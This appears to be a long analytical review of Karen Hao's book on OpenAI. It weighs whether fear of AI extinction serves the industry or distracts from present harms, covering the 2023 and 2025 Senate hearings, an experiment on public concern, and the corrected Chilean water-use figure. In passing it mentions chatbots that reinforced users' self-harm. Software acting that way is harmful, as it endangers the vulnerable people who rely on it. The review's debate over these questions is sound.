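Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned shortly before, refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI. He expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth as a result. After Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements for Vox, the company said it would not enforce them. Hao calls this period the "Omnicrisis" and argues that Altman was redefining the mission even then. Another safety researcher, Steven Adler, announced his departure in January 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher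 quits*, reported that Adler called the race towards AGI a "very risky gamble".

That April, Adler, Kokotajlo and ten other former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit. Adler discussed the brief on The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. They told the court that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control over the business to recruit staff, and had repeatedly assured them that this control was critical to the mission. Hao's book had not yet come out, so they weren't replying to her, but their account closely matches hers of how the mission attracts talent, and it comes from people who were recruited that way.

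### People who want nobody to build it

The inference doesn't hold for the doomers who want AI development to stop. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make no exception for careful companies. They want governments to ban the work by treaty and to monitor computing power so closely that nobody could privately run more than about eight of the best chips of 2024. This would give governments and inspectors a great deal of power and leave the companies with much less.

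Yudkowsky is an especially good test because he has been on both sides. According to Arc, he founded his institute in 2000 to help bring on the Singularity, the moment when technology starts to change too fast for people to follow. Two years earlier he had written, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He then decided that AI might destroy humanity. He still expected superhuman machines, so that expectation can't be what had made him want to build them. He had changed his mind about whether anyone could make them turn out well.

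Yudkowsky's warnings still helped the companies. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been trying to provoke him. But if Altman was even partly right, the most famous doomer helped create an industry he wants to shut down. That supports Hao's broader point that the belief was useful, but undermines her explanation of why it was useful.

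These campaigners also want the public to have a say. In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and thousands of others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. In *Obsolete*, Lovely takes the prospect of AGI seriously and offers a plan for deciding its future democratically. Malo Bourgon, who runs Yudkowsky's institute, appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking in an episode about whether fatalism was itself part of the danger. Hao similarly told Cadwalladr that the companies win once they convince everyone that their plans are inevitable.

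The pattern may look so strong in Hao's book partly because of whom she interviewed. Believers who decide that nobody should build AGI don't start AI companies or raise billions from investors, so a reporter who spends years interviewing people at the labs will mostly meet believers who concluded that someone should build it. The book is right to concentrate on them, because they have the power. But the claim that both camps want control should be narrowed to say that the believers who wanted control are the ones who got the money.

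### Why companies fight safety laws

AI companies spend a lot of money fighting laws meant to reduce the risk of extinction, which is odd if fear of extinction helps them. Hao says they can spend hundreds of millions trying to kill every bill that gets in their way. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic had asked for changes and then said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

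Most of the richest technology executives don't promote fears of extinction from AI, so a company can evidently grow very large on AI without frightening people. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company has perhaps gained more from the AI boom than any other, compared how AI works to how a microwave oven works. Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "hysterical" in 2016.

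This evidence counts against the theory that the industry invented the danger as a sales pitch, but it counts less against Hao's argument. Fear of AGI helps a company if the public also trusts that company to prevent the disaster, and a binding safety law would address the danger without relying on that trust. So an executive could sincerely warn about extinction and still lobby against every safety bill.

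Altman's record fits Hao's account better than the industry's record does. Shortly before his dismissal he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His essay *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, doesn't mention extinction. He may have become more hopeful, but he expressed the most fear when he needed Musk and less by the time he needed investors.

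### Sincere beliefs that pay

Hao mostly alleges that these beliefs serve OpenAI, and only sometimes that anyone is lying. She writes that OpenAI's mission "may have begun as a sincere stroke of idealism". On the podcast The Diary Of A CEO she was harsher, calling the companies' predictions a myth from which they profit enormously and saying internal documents showed them purposely creating the public mood they wanted. These positions are compatible, since people often promote sincere beliefs that also make them money. But someone who heard only the podcast could easily think she was calling the predictions a fraud.

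The evidence strongly suggests that ordinary staff are sincere. The writer Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that the promise of a world without disease or drudgery genuinely inspires many people who work in AI. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose a fortune over his fears. Jacob Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, a suspicion that Hao's harsher remarks encourage, though he was not responding to her.

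Sincerity doesn't clear the companies, though. Coxon's employers had the benefit of his work for years before he resigned.

### Reviews from people close to AI safety

Mowshowitz, Lovely, Adler and Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, do not appear to have answered Hao's portrait of the safety movement by name. Tufte (2026) gave Hao's book four stars out of five in a review, *Empires of AI*, on a site devoted partly to books on AI safety. Tufte had known almost nothing about OpenAI and wrote that the book forced a rethink of several things Tufte had been dismissive about. Tufte's reservations were about the empire metaphor.

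Johnson isn't a safety researcher, but he came closer to the objection one might have expected from safety researchers. He thought Hao didn't take the possibility of AGI seriously, and that this made her account of the fights at OpenAI somewhat one-sided. After more than twenty years as a technical writer, he had watched AI take over much of his work, so he found it harder to see the mission as a way to manipulate people. If AGI is a fantasy, the staff who fought over Altman were squabbling about who would lead their fellow believers, but if it is a real possibility, they had good reason to care who was in charge.

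## Whether fear of extinction hides present harms, and the dispute over the book's water figures

Hao claims that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the damage AI is already doing. Reveal's *The Race to Stop AI’s Threats to Democracy* (2025) introduced her with the view that Silicon Valley warns of science-fiction threats while the real risks are already here.

### The harms Hao puts first

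OpenAI needed a filter to catch racist, violent and sexual output before it could offer a text generator to millions of people. Through intermediary firms, it hired workers in Kenya to read some of the worst text on the internet, as well as vile passages it had its own models write, and sort the material by type and severity. Hao said in June 2025 that these workers earned at most a few dollars an hour and were left deeply traumatised, while researchers on the same models had million-dollar pay packages.

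Her list also includes artists who were not paid for work used as training data, Memphis residents who live near the roughly 35 gas turbines powering Elon Musk's supercomputer, and chatbot users whose self-harm the software reinforced. She told Democracy Now! that she had planned a book covering such harms one by one. But the artists, the Kenyan workers and a group of water activists in Chile all described feeling that they had lost any say over their future, and she came to see this loss as the larger harm and a threat to democracy.

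As an alternative, Hao would like to see more small AI models, trained on carefully chosen data, for jobs such as fitting renewable energy into the power grid or discovering drugs. In a January 2026 interview with The Intercept, she compared the word "AI" to the word "transportation", which covers both bicycles and rockets. She said companies advertise the benefits of the bicycle while they build the rocket. Her favourite example of a bicycle is Te Hiku Media's speech recognition model. The station needed software because very few people speak Māori well enough to transcribe old recordings by hand, and it promised the people who donated their voices that it would guard the data against other uses.

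Hao goes too far when she says this would bring the benefits of AI without any of the harms. A model that transcribes Māori can't write software or prove theorems, so giving up large general-purpose models means giving up some benefits. That may be a worthwhile trade, and people who fear extinction should like it too, since they don't worry about a speech recogniser escaping human control.

### Altman before the Senate

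Hao's main example of distraction is Sam Altman's first appearance before the US Senate, on 16 May 2023. In her account, talk of future catastrophe drew lawmakers' attention away from data work, copyright and the industry's use of resources.

The hearing was less apocalyptic than this suggests. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened it with a fake recording of his own voice, reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He went on to list disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud, and said perhaps the biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He then quoted Altman's earlier line about superhuman machine intelligence as the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

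Altman didn't correct him, but talked about jobs and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, remarked that unemployment was surely not Altman's worst fear and that Altman still hadn't told the senators what was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he thought could happen in many ways. In that exchange, at least, he had a clear opportunity to mention extinction and didn't, which counts against the claim that he was using it to distract the Senate.

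Copyright and resources did come up. A memo by the law firm Akin Gump (2023) listed intellectual property among the senators' concerns, along with disinformation, privacy and jobs. In the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Marcus mentions the energy use and "huge climate impact" of training models, but only as a reason for countries to agree on one set of rules.

Hao's argument is stronger when applied to the proposed remedy. Altman suggested that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability. Such a licence would address what a finished model can do, but not what the Kenyan workers earned, whose books went into the training data or where the cooling water came from. The offer also made a good impression. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large corporations ever pleading with senators to regulate them. An executive who volunteers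 for strict rules of one kind may well face fewer questions about rules of other kinds.

Extinction became more prominent after the hearing. Two weeks later, Altman joined hundreds of researchers and executives in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At another hearing that July, where Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio testified, Blumenthal said that the science-fiction image of a machine out of control "rivets" people's attention. His remarks, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, are better evidence for Hao's view than anything Altman said in May. Janet Haven, who heads the research institute Data & Society, shared Hao's worry and urged senators in a written statement not to let hypothetical dangers distract them from harms that Americans were already suffering.

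If fear of extinction had kept Congress from acting on these harms, Congress should have acted once Altman stopped spreading that fear. He returned to the Senate in May 2025, and Fortune (2025) described his testimony as very different from that of 2023. He now wanted regulation that "does not slow us down". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, complained that Altman was acting as if AI had no major downside, not even unemployment. Congress did not then take up data work or water. That same month the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, though the Senate later removed the ban. The main argument against regulation had become competition with China, which was at least as effective at preventing it.

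### An experiment on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of AI's existential risks distracts ordinary readers from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024, with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

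Three groups of participants read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines described AI as a threat to human survival, another's described immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, and the third's described benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Depending on the experiment, people then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

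Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms, which they rated as more likely than existential ones. In the first experiment, it made them think AI was slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

One exception came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for testing multiple hypotheses, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051 against 0.05), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants also rated existential catastrophe and immediate harms about equally for their impact if they occurred. People who took "extinction" literally would be unlikely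 to do that, so some participants may not have absorbed what they read.

The paper came out a month before Hao's book and responds to older versions of the argument. It is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't distract people from job losses and bias, though years of them might have more effect. Hoes was careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

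The experiments also didn't measure what lawmakers do. A person can worry about both extinction and unemployment, but a Senate committee has limited time, and hearings on one leave less time for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a research review published in September 2026, also separates individuals from institutions. It treats the result as evidence against the simple theory that individuals are distracted, but leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators. Hao's Senate example concerns that open question. The two hearings of 2023 suggest that lawmakers' interest did move towards extinction, but not that they would otherwise have passed laws about data work.

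Campaigners against extinction may have their own reasons to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that warnings of extinction had failed to produce lasting public action, and that people became more concerned when they heard about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. Defenders of the warnings reply that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious discussion. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 academic article whose title sums up this reply, disputes a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. No safety researcher appears to have answered Hao by name on the claim that fear of extinction hides present harms.

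### The argument returns in autumn 2026

Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for AI development to slow down in September 2026, in the days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) wrote that whatever these men believed, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She also asked whether the warnings were hype to attract investment, and linked there to The Intercept's interview with Hao.

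Lennard found the timing suspicious, because people of all political persuasions were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But if the executives meant to distract the protesters, they were not succeeding. The opposition had grown during years of headlines about extinction, and Hao had said in January that protests had already blocked more than $60 billion worth of data centre projects.

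The following month, the science writer Philip Ball made a stronger claim in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argued that the industry itself had imposed the story of extinction on the public and had "groomed" people for years to be stunned by it. He also complained that journalists assumed the people who make a technology must know best about its dangers. That complaint is fair, but his history is less convincing, because the industry spread the story widely without inventing it. The earlier warnings he mentions include those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom had an AI company to promote.

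### A thousand times too much water

The case for lawmakers putting present harms first depends on measuring those harms correctly, and Hao got one of them badly wrong. She wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, a district on the edge of Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's roughly 88,000 residents, and she repeated the comparison in interviews.

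In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (November 2025), Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism group in Washington, DC, worked through the endnote behind the claim. Google's filing with the Chilean government gave a flow of 169 litres a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. Hao had divided this by 5,097,946 litres, which she took to be a year's residential use in Cerrillos, and got a ratio of 1,045.

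But 5,097,946 litres a year among 88,000 people comes to 0.16 litres per person per day, less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking and washing. Masley suspected that the figure was in cubic metres, each of which holds 1,000 litres. That would make it about 159 litres per person per day, close to the Chilean average of 180 that he cites.

A commenter on his post noticed another sign in the same chapter that the Chile figure was wrong. Hao had written that a planned Google data centre in Uruguay would use two million gallons of water a day, as much as 55,000 people. The one in Chile would use almost twice that amount, so it could not plausibly use as much as 88 million people.

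| Assumption | Data centre, litres a year | Cerrillos residents, litres a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao's original figures | 5.33 billion | 5.10 million | 1,045 |
| Hao's corrected figures | 5.33 billion | 5.10 billion | 1.045 |
| A million gallons a day | 1.38 billion | 5.10 billion | 0.27 |

Masley's own estimate was lower still, at 0.22 times the city's use. The main reason is that 169 litres a second is the most the data centre could legally draw, and he doesn't think it would draw that much. A Google data centre in Oregon with the same daily limit used about a fifth of it. For Cerrillos he allowed a million gallons a day, roughly a quarter of the limit, and worked this out as 3 percent of the supply of a water system serving 650,000 people. Three percent of those people is 19,500, which is apparently how he arrived at 0.22 of the 88,000 in Cerrillos. The system also supplies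 businesses, so this method assumes more water per person than the table does. (Masley made a slip of his own: a million gallons a day is about 1.4 billion litres a year, and he wrote 1.77 billion.)

He accused Hao of being wrong by a factor of 4,500. A plain error accounts for a factor of 1,000, and the remaining factor of 4.5 depends on a guess about how much water a data centre that didn't exist would have used.

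### From reply to correction

Hao answered in the comments under Masley's post. She said most of his criticisms came down to philosophical differences, but she explained the Cerrillos figure. SMAPA, the local water agency, had provided it in response to a freedom of information request for residential use in litres. The numbers had seemed strange to her too. Her Chilean collaborator asked the agency whether it really meant cubic metres and heard nothing back, so they consulted local journalists and organisations, who corroborated the numbers.

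Hao had correctly suspected the mistake but printed the figure anyway. She could have confirmed it without the agency, because nobody lives on 0.16 litres of water a day. Masley told her that the document she had sent him gave no units. She later wrote that the document wrongly gave the units as litres.

She admitted the error on Twitter that month and thanked Masley, as WIRED (2025) reported. In a full correction on 17 December, Hao (2025) confirmed that the figures were in cubic metres and took responsibility for not checking whether they made sense. According to the new sentence in the book, the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

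Hao refused to reduce the 169 litres a second to a more likely figure. She wrote that researchers don't agree on what discount to apply, and that companies sometimes ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it sought 48 percent more for three data centres in Spain. Those are reasonable grounds for using the maximum, but readers can't tell from the new sentence that the figure is a maximum.

Hao also corrected a forecast of AI's water use worldwide. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The researchers she cited were forecasting withdrawal, which includes water that power stations take in and then return. They expected only about a tenth of the total to evaporate. She changed the verb to "use" and explained that the total includes water for generating electricity.

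Masley added a note to his post the next day. He praised Hao for being "super direct" and for fixing the two major problems he had found, but said he still disagreed with some of her presentation. He had pointed out, for instance, that data centres use 0.12 percent of the water in the Arizona county that includes Phoenix, while golf courses use 3.8 percent. In his view, a town that supplies a data centre is trading some water for tax revenue.

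Hao is more interested in whether the town agreed to the trade. The activists in Cerrillos told her they expected no tax revenue, because they believed Google would pay its taxes where its offices were registered. Pointing out that the percentage is small doesn't answer that complaint, but readers can use such percentages to judge how much water is at stake, and Hao's chapter often left them out.

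The error invalidates the book's most startling example of a company plundering a poorer country. It also gives readers a reason to check Hao's other figures before repeating them, since four fact-checkers and six months of reviews missed the claim that one building used as much water as 88 million people. But Masley's post was about water, and he did not use it to defend effective altruism against her. Hao's account of doomers and boomers rests on interviews, emails and company memos, which the mistake over Chilean water units does not affect.
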